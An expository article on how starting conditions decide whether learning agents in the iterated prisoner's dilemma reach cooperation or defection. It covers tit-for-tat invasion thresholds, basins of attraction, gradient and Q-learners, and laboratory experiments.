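# Can cooperation arise from widespread defection? How starting conditions shape learning agents in social dilemmas

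## The games, the strategies and what counts as a starting point

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use such games to study how cooperation can arise among agents that pursue only their own payoff. When the same players meet repeatedly, mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both persist, so where the agents start learning can determine which one they reach. Cooperation here means only that the players benefit each other. It can harm outsiders, as when pricing algorithms learn to collude against customers. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) study the subject for this reason in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

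### The payoffs

The standard social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Historians usually credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever its payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S. The table gives the most common payoffs, a version written in costs and benefits, and a related game, the stag hunt.

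| Own move, other's move | Payoff to self | Common values | Cost-benefit form | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | R (reward) | 3 | b − c | 4 |
| C, D | S (sucker's payoff) | 0 | −c | 0 |
| D, C | T (temptation) | 5 | b | 3 |
| D, D | P (punishment) | 1 | 0 | 3 |

With the common values, a player facing a cooperator gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, while a player facing a defector gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives the higher payoff in both cases, so two self-interested players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the game played once, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only its own move. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that taking turns at exploiting each other yields less than steady cooperation.

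*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) uses the cost-benefit form, in which a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b, with b greater than c. Defecting then saves exactly c whatever the other player does, which simplifies the algebra. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not fit this form, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. A threshold stated in b and c therefore does not apply to them directly.

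The stag hunt differs only in that R exceeds T, so nobody gains by defecting against a partner who cooperates. Two hunters can catch a stag together, worth 4 to each, or either can catch a hare alone, worth 3. A hunter who goes for stag alone gets nothing. Each does best by doing what the other does, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. The first is better for both hunters, but hunting hare is safer. The philosopher Skyrms (2001) points out in *The Stag Hunt* that a hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to do either will go for hare, because stag gives an expected 2 and hare a certain 3.

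### What repetition changes

Suppose that after every round of the prisoner's dilemma another follows with probability δ. The mathematics is almost the same if δ is instead a discount factor, which makes each later round count for less. One player uses grim trigger, which cooperates until anyone defects and then defects for good. A partner who always cooperates earns 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). A partner who defects from the start earns 5 once and 1 a round thereafter, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting once δ reaches one half. At δ = 0.9, the totals are 30 for cooperating and 14 for defecting.

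Defection is still an equilibrium, because each attempt to cooperate with a player who always defects lowers a player's payoff by 1 and brings nothing in return. Skyrms works through a case with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a continuation probability of 0.6. Two trigger players earn 7.5 each, a defector facing a trigger player earns 7, two defectors earn 5 each, and a trigger player facing a defector earns 4. With these payoffs, the repeated game is a stag hunt, where cooperation is risky but no longer irrational.

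The argument holds only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, both will defect in that round. Cooperation in the second-to-last round therefore can't be rewarded, so they will defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

When players may use any strategy, the game has many equilibria. The folk theorem, in the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, implies that for any fraction between 0 and 1, some equilibrium has the players cooperating in exactly that fraction of rounds. Wolfe and Plotkin conclude that equilibrium analysis alone is not enough to predict which outcome a population will reach. Predicting that requires following how the players learn.

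### The strategies

Most of the research restricts players to strategies that depend only on the previous round. Such a strategy lists a response to each of that round's four possible outcomes.

| Strategy | After C, C | After own C, other's D | After own D, other's C | After D, D | Degree of reciprocity r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect (ALLD) | D | D | D | D | 0 |
| Always-cooperate (ALLC) | C | C | C | C | 0 |
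| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | C | D | C | D | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | C | C with probability g, otherwise D | C | C with probability g, otherwise D | 1 − g |
| Grim trigger, one-round form | C | D | D | D | depends on own last move |
| Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) | C | D | D | C | depends on own last move |

The last column measures how much more likely a player is to cooperate after the other player cooperates than after the other player defects. Unconditional cooperators (ALLC) and unconditional defectors (ALLD) both score zero because they ignore the other player's moves, so by this measure ALLC is closer to ALLD than to tit-for-tat.

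The payoffs determine how generous GTFT can be. The formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets g at the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, g is one third (the entry prints 25%, which does not follow from the formula). In the cost-benefit form, g is 1 − c/b.

Some of these strategies last better than others once agents learn. Bertrand and colleagues list only three that can reproduce themselves when two learners with a one-round memory estimate the value of each move: ALLD, grim trigger and Pavlov. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) reports the same three when agents rarely experiment, and finds TFT and ALLC unstable throughout. TFT is unstable even though it won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in the early 1980s. Suppose two agents play TFT and one defects once by mistake. If the other retaliates, its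 payoffs alternate endlessly between 5 and 0, which is worth about 26 at δ = 0.9. If it cooperates instead, mutual cooperation resumes, which is worth 30. An agent that meets this situation often enough will learn to cooperate where TFT would retaliate.

Pavlov is an equilibrium only if δ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P). For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that threshold is 1, so Pavlov is never an equilibrium. The threshold is also 1 in the cost-benefit form when b = 2c, where *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* finds that grim trigger can still be stable. Results from one payoff table therefore may not hold for another.

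### Two kinds of independent learner

In the older models, each player has a fixed strategy, and strategies that score well spread by reproduction or imitation. Under the usual rule, the replicator dynamics, a strategy's next share of the population is its present share multiplied by its score and divided by the average score. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe this approach as looking outward and note that it requires players to know what others earn. An independent learner instead works from its own payoffs and does not model how the others are learning.

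A gradient learner holds a probability of cooperating for each situation. It plays a long repeated game, works out how its payoff would change if each probability were slightly higher, and moves all of them a small step in the direction that raises the payoff. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, write the step as

p′ = proj[p + η∇π(p, q)]

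where p is the learner's strategy, q the partner's, π the learner's payoff, ∇π the direction in which that payoff rises fastest, and η the step size (0.001 in their main runs). The operation proj pulls any probability that has strayed outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit. The rule treats q as fixed, although the partner is usually adjusting too.

Wolfe and Plotkin show that when strategies respond only to the other player's last move, each extra act of cooperation lowers the learner's payoff by c and raises it, on average, by r times b. Here r is the partner's degree of reciprocity, or how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. The learner therefore becomes more cooperative when r is above c/b and less cooperative when it is below. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, the threshold is a difference of 50 percentage points.

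A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values, instead of probabilities. With a one-round memory the table has eight entries, one for each move in each of the four situations. Every round it does the following:

1. It looks up the situation, that is, what both players did last time.
2. It takes the move with the higher Q-value, except that with a small probability ε it experiments.
3. It receives its payoff and sees the new situation.
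4. It shifts the estimate for the move it made towards the payoff plus the discounted value of the best move available next.

In symbols, the last step is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[payoff + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

where s is the situation, a the move, s′ the new situation and α the learning rate. Take payoffs of 5, 3, 1, 0, with δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. A learner that values defection after mutual defection at 20, its highest estimate in that situation, and then gets another round of mutual defection lowers the figure to 19.9. At 10 the estimate would stay put, because 10 is what mutual defection for ever is worth.

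### Three things called initial conditions

Papers on this subject use "initial condition" for the mix of strategies in the population, for each agent's starting policy, and for an agent's starting value estimates. The mix is the share of agents playing ALLD, TFT and so on. A policy belongs to one agent and includes its responses to situations that have not yet come up. Only learners such as Q-learners have value estimates. A table of Q-values determines which move the agent prefers, but many tables give the same preferences. McAvoy and colleagues even count the starting distribution of strategies as part of the learning rule, so two agents with the same update step but different starting distributions are different learners.

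The initial cooperation rate is a poor guide to a population's mix of strategies, its agents' policies or their value estimates. Suppose two populations each have ten Q-learners, again with δ = 0.9. Nine agents in each begin as ALLD, while the tenth begins as ALLC in the first population and as TFT in the second. One agent in ten cooperates in the opening round of both, but only the second population contains a reciprocator, and the tenth agents will respond differently to a defection. The defectors' estimates can differ too. Say that in the first population they value defection after mutual defection at 10 and cooperation at 9, which is accurate among defectors, and that in the second these values are 20 and 19. All eighteen defectors behave identically at first, but if one with the higher estimates keeps meeting defection, its estimate for defection will fall below 19 after eleven rounds,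 and it will then try cooperating.

McAvoy and colleagues give a starker example with gradient learners in fixed pairs. Two players who begin as ALLC learn to defect against each other, while two who begin as TFT keep cooperating, though both pairs cooperate fully at the start. The outcomes differ because r exceeds the c/b threshold with a TFT partner (r = 1) but not with an ALLC partner (r = 0), with whom cooperating earns nothing extra.

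### Basins of attraction

The basin of attraction of an outcome is the set of starting points from which a learning process leads to that outcome. In the stag hunt, the starting point is the share of the population that hunts stag. The payoff is 4 times that share for hunting stag and 3 for hunting hare, so the two are equal when three quarters of the population hunts stag. Under the replicator dynamics, a population that starts below this threshold ends with everyone hunting hare, and one that starts above it ends with everyone hunting stag. The basin of the bad outcome, in which everyone hunts hare, therefore covers three quarters of the range of starting shares. Skyrms says that the dynamics carry a population that starts near all-hare back to it, and that the same holds for a large class of adaptive rules.

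With three strategies, the line becomes a triangle and the mark becomes a border across it. Each corner represents a population that uses only one strategy. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) plots a case where a straight border divides the space of mixes into two basins. For a pair of Q-learners, the space has sixteen dimensions, one for each learner's eight estimates, and no simple picture of it exists.

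Because of chance, the same start may lead to cooperation in one run and defection in the next. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, therefore define a stochastic basin of attraction as the long-run probability of finding the learners at a given equilibrium, for a stated distribution of starting points. The distribution matters because it determines how often agents start as defectors. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) draws starting Q-values at random between S and T. If the draws are independent, a table will favour defection in all four situations only one time in sixteen, so we can learn little about agents that begin as defectors from a cooperation rate averaged over such starts. The conditional basin, which Martucci and colleagues define as the probability of reaching an equilibrium from one particular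 starting profile, is more relevant to those agents.

The question is which learners reach lasting cooperation from a start of mostly defection, and why. McAvoy and colleagues observe that if all gradient learners begin as ALLD, changing partners cannot get them out of defection, because no partner rewards cooperation. Escape therefore requires either some variation in the starting strategies, such as a few agents that don't play ALLD, or a learner that does something other than follow its current gradient.

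## How many reciprocators a population of defectors needs

The simplest case is a few tit-for-tat (TFT) players among defectors. Biologists worked out when TFT could spread in such a population long before anyone trained learning agents on the problem. In their models of fixed strategies, where every player meets all the others equally often, TFT spreads only if its players earn more than the defectors.

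### The threshold for tit-for-tat

The table gives the expected payoffs over a whole repeated game, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and δ = 0.9.

| Payoff to | Against TFT | Against ALLC | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| ALLC | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| ALLD | 14 | 50 | 10 |

Suppose a share x of the population plays TFT and the rest play ALLD. A TFT player earns 30x + 9(1 − x) on average, and a defector earns 14x + 10(1 − x). These payoffs are equal when x is 1/17, or about 5.9%.

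The same comparison works for any payoffs. Against a defector, a TFT player earns P − S less than another defector would, because it cooperates once before it starts to retaliate. Against a TFT player, it earns (R − δP)/(1 − δ) − T more than a defector would. Weighting the loss by 1 − x and the gain by x, and setting them equal, gives the threshold

x* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − δP)/(1 − δ) − T]

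Under the replicator dynamics, tit-for-tat (TFT) spreads among defectors only if its initial share exceeds a threshold, which *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) calls the invasion barrier. A population that starts with 10% TFT has 10.6% in the next generation and eventually consists entirely of TFT players. One that starts with 5% falls to 4.9% in the next generation and eventually has none.

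The threshold depends heavily on how long the games last. At δ = 0.5, a defector earns 6 against a TFT player, the same as each of two TFT players earns against the other, so TFT cannot outearn ALLD whatever its share of the population. The threshold is 50% at δ = 0.6 and approaches zero as δ approaches 1.

The threshold also depends on which reciprocal strategy the minority plays. Grim trigger has the same threshold as TFT because the two behave identically towards defectors and towards themselves. If GTFT forgives one defection in three, it earns only 6 from a defector, who earns 26, and the threshold at δ = 0.9 rises from 5.9% to 50%. With these payoffs, no share of Pavlov players is large enough. Pavlov offers cooperation again every second round, so a defector facing it earns about 31, more than the 30 that each of two Pavlov players earns when they meet. Forgiveness may help a cooperative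 population to last, but it lowers reciprocators' payoffs while most of the population still defects.

All of this assumes that strategies spread by earning more than their rivals. Learners that follow payoff gradients instead change their own strategies. An initial group of agents with fixed behaviour can also persist among Q-learners without earning more than any other agent.

### Why unconditional cooperators do not help

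TFT can earn more than defectors when it makes up 6% of the population, but ALLC earns less than they do at any share, even 99%. At δ = 0.9, a defector earns 20 more than an unconditional cooperator when the partner is ALLC (50 against 30) and 10 more when the partner is ALLD (10 against 0).

Adding ALLC to a population that already contains TFT raises the share TFT needs to outearn ALLD. If y is the share of ALLC, TFT's share x must exceed (1 + 19y)/17. With 10% ALLC, TFT needs about 17% of the population instead of 5.9%. TFT players also gain from meeting unconditional cooperators, but defectors gain more, collecting 50 from each one.

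ALLC helps the defectors only briefly, because it earns so little among them. Under the replicator dynamics, a 10% share of ALLC falls below 1% within three generations. It changes the final outcome only if TFT starts close to its threshold. A population of 6% TFT and 94% ALLD ends in cooperation, but if a tenth of the population switches from ALLD to ALLC at the start, it ends in defection. With 7% TFT, cooperation recovers after the same switch. In both cases, the switch raises the initial cooperation rate.

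### Clusters

Six per cent is still a large share for a strategy that has only just appeared. Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton pointed out in 1981 that a much rarer group can succeed if its members meet one another more often than they would by chance, for example because they are relatives who live near each other.

If a group of TFT players is so small that ordinary defectors almost never meet its members, the defectors earn 10 each at δ = 0.9. A TFT player that plays a share p of its games within the group earns 30p + 9(1 − p), which exceeds 10 when p is above 1/21, or about 5%. This holds even if the group makes up only one in ten thousand of the population. The next table compares this threshold for p with x* for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

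| δ | Expected rounds | TFT share needed with random meetings | Share of a TFT player's games needed within a rare cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | impossible | 20% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Clustering helps most when games are short. At δ = 0.6, a TFT player needs one game in six to be against another TFT player, whereas if players met at random, half the population would have to play TFT. In long games the two figures are close, although the first is a share of a player's games and the second is a share of the population.

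A cluster of unconditional cooperators (ALLC) can also begin to spread, but only if its members play each other in more than a third of their games. As the cluster grows, defectors begin to meet its members and profit more from them.

Clustering doesn't help defectors invade a population of TFT players. The TFT players earn 30 each, while a defector gets 14 from a TFT player and only 10 from another defector, so defectors who kept together would do even worse. Axelrod and Hamilton therefore expected reciprocity to be hard to dislodge once established. That conclusion holds against ALLD, but the effects of mutation show that ALLC can weaken a population of TFT players.

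### Chance and mutation

The threshold x* comes from a model with an infinitely large population, where a strategy below the threshold always shrinks. In a finite population, TFT can cross the threshold through a few chance births. Nowak and colleagues modelled this with a population of constant size N. At each step, one player reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen player. A parameter w sets how much the game contributes to fitness. If the game had no effect on fitness, a single newcomer's descendants would eventually take over the population with probability 1/N. Selection favours TFT replacing ALLD if the descendants of a single TFT player take over with a probability greater than 1/N.

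For large populations and small w, the condition is that x* is below one third. Equivalently, TFT must outearn ALLD in a population where one player in three uses TFT. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, games must average more than 3 rounds, which means δ must be above two thirds. Small populations need longer games, averaging more than 6.75 rounds for four players and more than 10.5 for three.

Selection can favour the replacement of defectors even though it works against the first reciprocator. In a population of 100 with δ = 0.9, a lone tit-for-tat (TFT) player earns 9 while each defector earns slightly more than 10, and TFT players earn less than defectors until there are eight of them. TFT's overall chance of taking over is still higher than the 1% expected without selection, because its later advantage outweighs this initial disadvantage.

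The effect is often small. With w = 0.001, the chance of success in this example is about 1.2%, so nearly all lone reciprocators still die out. The effect also weakens in very large populations. Among 10,000 players, TFT has to reach nearly 600 by luck before selection favours it, and for any fixed w the probability of success goes to zero as the population grows. Very small populations are also unfavourable, because helping a partner means helping a sizeable part of the competition. Nowak and colleagues found that TFT's prospects are best in populations of intermediate size.

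Repeated mutation reintroduces TFT until it spreads, but it also introduces other strategies. In 2005, Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak studied a finite population in which players could mutate between ALLD, TFT and ALLC, and playing TFT slightly reduced a player's payoff. The population cycled repeatedly from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD.

The payoffs at δ = 0.9 explain the cycle. Once the defectors are gone, TFT and ALLC players both earn 30 from every partner, so nothing keeps TFT common, and even a slight payoff disadvantage for TFT favours ALLC. A rare defector then earns 14 from each TFT player and 50 from each ALLC player. Its average exceeds 30 once the share of TFT falls below five ninths, so defection spreads again.

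Mutation can carry the population from any mix of strategies to any other, so in the very long run, the share of time it spends near each strategy doesn't depend on where it began. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak found conditions in which it spends nearly all its time at TFT, even though ALLD is the only strategy that is strictly the best reply to itself. But the very long run may be too far off to matter. In the example with 100 players, if one birth in 100,000 produces a TFT mutant, it takes about 80,000 generations on average for TFT to take over a population of defectors.

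Similar cycles appear when players can choose any probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates, and any probability after the other defects. Wolfe and Plotkin recount that when Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated such strategies, imitation usually led to unconditional defection, but occasionally TFT spread first and allowed GTFT to follow. The order probably matters because TFT needs only 5.9% of the population to spread among defectors, while GTFT needs 50%. When Imhof and Nowak later added mutation, populations alternated between cooperative and uncooperative phases instead of staying at GTFT.

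### Larger sets of strategies

The threshold x* applies when a population contains only one reciprocal strategy and ALLD, but a strategy may face many rivals at once. Dal Bó and Pujals (2020), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, looked for strategies that have a large basin of attraction under the replicator dynamics no matter which finite set of other strategies is present. Assuming patient players who occasionally make mistakes, they found that such strategies exist, that none of them is unforgiving, and that the symmetric ones cooperate. Grim trigger does as well as TFT against ALLD when nobody errs, but a single mistake permanently ends cooperation between two grim players.

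Two studies from 2026 map basins of attraction in games that give players options the standard repeated game rules out. In the first, *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, players can start over. A defector who can leave after exploiting someone escapes TFT's retaliation, so cooperation needs some other protection. In this model, each agent follows a fixed list of m moves, then repeats the last one forever. Two partners continue through their lists as long as their moves match. After the first mismatch, they go back to the beginning, as two new partners would.

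Cooperation can survive here if every relationship opens with a period of mutual defection, known as hazing. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and very patient players, one round of hazing is not enough. A player who defects in the second round of every relationship earns 1 and then 5, an average of 3, the same as from lasting cooperation. With two rounds of hazing, a player who defects in the third earns 1, 1 and 5, an average of 2.3, and would do better to cooperate.

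When m = 3 and δ = 0.9, only two sequences are stable: permanent defection, and two defections followed by permanent cooperation. The population ends in defection if permanent defectors outnumber players of the other stable sequence by more than 1.42 to 1, regardless of what everyone else plays. This happens from 41% of starting mixes drawn uniformly at random. With longer lists the share falls, to at most 10% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, this bound falls to 1/17, the same as the TFT threshold, because the two formulas become identical when S = 0. The bound falls to zero if players also become perfectly patient.

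That result is less encouraging for a population that starts out mostly defecting. With m = 10 there are 1,024 possible sequences, so permanent defectors make up about 0.1% of a random mix on average. A small basin therefore means that defection rarely wins from a varied start. At m = 3, any population with more than 59% permanent defectors still ends in defection.

Cooperation is also less valuable when it arrives late. At δ = 0.9, a relationship is worth 30 with immediate cooperation, 26.2 with two rounds of hazing, and 20.6 with six. The restart study estimated the basins for m = 7 from 100,000 simulated starting mixes, and sequences with long hazing had the largest. The most rewarding stable sequence has the shortest hazing, but its basin shrinks as m grows because more of the other sequences exploit it.

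Defection becomes a problem again when relationships break up by accident. If one in ten relationships restarts each round despite the partners agreeing, the bound on defection's basin returns to 1/17, even for perfectly patient players with unlimited lists. If at least half restart this way, no cooperative sequence is stable.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), players can read each other's strategies before acting. One player, the dictator, either splits an endowment of 60 equally with a recipient or keeps all of it. Each strategy is a short text in ordinary language, and a large language model works out what the dictator's text implies for that recipient. Every player takes both roles.

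A reciprocator in this game can refuse to share with a defector at their first meeting, so it loses nothing by being conditional. The term P − S in the formula for x* is therefore zero, and so is the threshold. Universal defection is still a Nash equilibrium, but a population doesn't stay there under the dynamics Glass uses, because each strategy's next share grows exponentially with its expected payoff and never reaches zero. Against a population of pure defectors, seven of the other strategies earn exactly what a defector earns, so the first update would leave defectors with only about an eighth of the population.

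The starting mix determines which kind of cooperation emerges. Glass ran the dynamics of nine strategies under strong selection from 2,000 random starting mixes. In 79.6% of runs, the population reached an equilibrium divided equally among three conditional strategies, with unconditional cooperators extinct. In the other 20.4%, unconditional cooperators survived at equilibrium as 17% of the population.

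The outcome depends mostly on two of the nine strategies, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry. Cooperation coalition takes from defectors and from anyone who shares with them, including unconditional cooperators. Chivalry treats each recipient as that recipient would treat an unconditional cooperator, so it takes from the coalition. The starting shares of these two strategies predict the outcome for 91% of starts, compared with 94% for all nine shares. Chivalry needs to begin with roughly 10% of the population plus 1.3 times the coalition's share. The coalition earns slightly more in an evenly mixed population, and strong selection turns that small lead into odds of about 20 to 1 after one update.

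Among conditional cooperators, unconditional cooperators earn as much as everyone else, so their numbers can drift upward, and each one raises the earnings of any defector who appears. This is how the downturn begins in the mutation cycles. The coalition prevents this drift by exploiting unconditional cooperators. However, the split between the two equilibria is specific to these nine strategies, and the second equilibrium appears only when selection is strong.

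### The threshold in human experiments

Experimental economists call x* the size of the basin of attraction of always-defect. In their interpretation, a player should try cooperating only if they believe the chance that their partner will reciprocate is above x*. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) tested whether x* predicts behaviour with 266 students at New York University. Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a new random partner for each. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and R and δ varied between groups. The last column gives the estimated share of ALLD in games late in the session.

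| δ | R | x* | Cooperated in round 1, first game | Cooperated in round 1, all games | ALLD, late games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | none | 34% | 10% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% | 53% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% | 65% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% | 0% |

Beginners' behaviour bears little relation to x*, but experienced players' behaviour follows it fairly closely. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that whether cooperation was an equilibrium had no significant further effect once they accounted for the size of the basin.

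If x* were an exact dividing line, cooperation would rise where the first-game cooperation rate is above it and fall where the rate is below it. This holds in four of the five treatments that have a threshold. The clearest case is δ = 0.75 with R = 40, where 63% of players defected at first, but the 37% who cooperated exceeded the threshold of 27%, and cooperation grew. The exception is δ = 0.5 with R = 48, where cooperation began at 57%, well above the threshold of 38%, and declined. Some of those early cooperators were probably not reciprocators. By the late games, an estimated 38% of players used TFT, 7% used ALLC and 53% used ALLD, so the TFT share was almost exactly at the threshold.

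Players seem to have learned from the partners they happened to meet. In the treatment with δ = 0.75 and R = 40, a partner who opened one game by cooperating made a player 34 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next, although the next partner was usually someone else. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a model in which players update their beliefs about the shares of TFT and ALLD, and used it to simulate 1,000 sessions per treatment over many more games than the players had played. No simulated session reached full cooperation in treatments where x* was above one half, but average cooperation came close to 100% where x* was 16%.

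The same pattern holds across laboratories. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 papers with 32 treatments and 2,415 participants. In the first game, 54% of players opened with cooperation where the threshold x* was below one half, and 36% where it was not. By the fifteenth game, the figures were 63% and 20%. A threshold below one half doesn't guarantee much cooperation, and how far below matters. With δ = 0.875, one treatment with x* at about 5% had 86% cooperation in the seventh game, while another with x* at 35% had about one-third cooperation. Above one half, further increases in x* made no clear difference to cooperation by the fifteenth game.

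The pooled data can't show that x* is the best measure. A rival index, the gap between δ and the value of δ at which x* would equal one half, has a correlation of −0.92 with x* in the seventh game, so the existing treatments can't separate the two. The basin also helps to explain behaviour where the theory behind it does not strictly apply. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that it accounts for an important part of the variation in initial cooperation when players know how many rounds there will be, even though backward induction predicts no cooperation in that case.

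## Starting learners as unconditional or conditional cooperators

Unlike players with a fixed strategy, learners stop cooperating when it lowers their payoff, so agents that begin by cooperating can end up defecting. Whether they do depends mostly on how they respond to each other's moves, and much less on how often they cooperate at the start. We can see why with just two gradient learners.

### The return on cooperating

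Suppose two learners respond only to each other's last move. Each cooperates with probability p after the other cooperates and with probability q, its forgiveness, after the other defects. The degree of reciprocity r is then p − q. Let x₁ be the learner's long-run cooperation rate and x₂ its partner's. The partner cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection, and with a probability r₂ higher after cooperation, so

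x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁

The learner receives b whenever its partner cooperates and pays c whenever it cooperates itself. Its average payoff per round is

π₁ = bx₂ − cx₁ = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁

The learner cannot influence bq₂, so cooperating more raises its payoff only when br₂ − c is positive, which means r₂ must be above the threshold c/b.

The payoff is linear in x₁, so the rule holds for large changes as well as small ones. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) divides strategies in the same way. If everyone in a population uses a strategy whose p − q is above a threshold, a single player does best by always cooperating. Below the threshold, the player does best by always defecting, and at the threshold every strategy earns the same.

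Whether a learner at first becomes more or less cooperative depends on its partner's reciprocity, not its own. Consider a reciprocator (p = 0.9, q = 0.1) paired with an unconditional cooperator (p = q = 0.9), with b = 1 and c = 0.5. The reciprocator at first becomes less cooperative, because its partner cooperates just as often whatever it does. The unconditional cooperator at first becomes more cooperative, because its partner responds to its behavior.

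A gradient learner changes x₁ by adjusting p₁ and q₁. Wolfe and Plotkin give the two slopes, which in terms of the partner's cooperation rate are

∂π₁/∂p₁ = (br₂ − c)x₂ / (1 − r₁r₂)

∂π₁/∂q₁ = (br₂ − c)(1 − x₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)

The learner uses p₁ only after its partner has cooperated, so the slope in p₁ is proportional to how often the partner cooperates. It uses q₁ only after its partner has defected, so the slope in q₁ is proportional to how often the partner defects. Both slopes have the same sign as br₂ − c.

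### Four pairs of identical learners

The table shows four pairs of learners with b = 1 and c = 0.5. Both learners in a pair start with the same strategy, take equally small steps and make no mistakes.

| Starting p and q | Cooperation at the start | r | br − c | Final p and q | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 90% | 0 | −0.5 | 0.09 and 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 and 0.5 | 91% | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.50 and 0 | 0% |
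| 0.9 and 0.1 | 50% | 0.8 | +0.3 | 1 and 0.14 | 100% |
| 0.6 and 0.05 | 11% | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0.61 and 0.11 | 23% |

The pair at p = q = 0.9 cooperates in nine rounds out of ten, but neither learner gets anything in return. The slopes are −0.45 for p and −0.05 for q, so each learner lowers p nine times as fast as q. This pushes r below zero, which makes cooperating even less worthwhile. Later q also falls to zero, and cooperation stops.

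The pair at p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 cooperates in only half of all rounds, because each defection usually sets off another. An extra unit of cooperation takes 0.5 from a learner's payoff and brings back 0.8. Both slopes start at about +0.42, so p and q rise together until p reaches 1. From then on, each learner always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection, so the pair settles into full cooperation.

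The final values come from the fact that q² + (1 − p)² stays constant as an identical pair learns, which we can show by dividing one slope by the other. On a plot of p against q, each pair therefore moves along an arc of a circle centred on tit-for-tat, where p = 1 and q = 0. A pair above the threshold moves towards higher p and q, and a pair below it moves towards lower p and q.

McAvoy and colleagues contrasted ALLC and TFT pairs, which are the extreme cases, with r at 0 and 1. The pair at 0.95 and 0.5 lies between them. It starts with the highest cooperation rate in the table but still ends in defection because its r of 0.45 is below the threshold of 0.5, so some reciprocity may not be enough to sustain cooperation.

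Random starts seldom meet this condition. If p and q are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, r exceeds one half for one learner in eight, and for both learners in one pair in 64. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 1,000 isolated pairs from such starts, adding a little noise to each update. By step 1,240, 98.9% of the pairs were cooperating less than 5% of the time. The other 11 pairs were close to full cooperation, and their initial cooperation rates had ranged from 43% to 87%.

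### Conditional cooperation can soften

When br₂ exceeds c, a learner raises both p and its forgiveness. Being more forgiving improves its own payoff but lowers its r, which weakens the partner's incentive to cooperate.

In the last row of the table, this stops cooperation from growing. The partners usually defect, so forgiveness applies much more often than p and at first rises eight times as fast. The degree of reciprocity falls from 0.55 to 0.5, where the return on cooperating is zero, and the pair stops learning with cooperation at 23%. Starting above the threshold guarantees that cooperation will rise, but it may not reach 100%.

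The TFT pair described by McAvoy and colleagues avoids this problem because neither player ever sees a defection, which makes the slope for forgiveness (q) zero. Suppose instead that each player makes the wrong move once in 1,000 times, so that p = 0.999 and q = 0.001. Each mistake now sets off repeated retaliation, and in the long run the pair cooperates in only half of all rounds. A little forgiveness stops the retaliation, so the slope for q rises to about 62. With a step size of 0.001, one step raises forgiveness from 0.1% to about 6% and cooperation from 50% to 98%.

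With a step size of 0.02, which Wolfe and Plotkin used for their isolated pairs, the same slope would push q well past its upper limit, making both players unconditional cooperators in a single step. Their r would then be zero, and they would slide into defection like the first pair in the table. For conditional cooperators, learning speed can therefore matter as much as the starting strategy.

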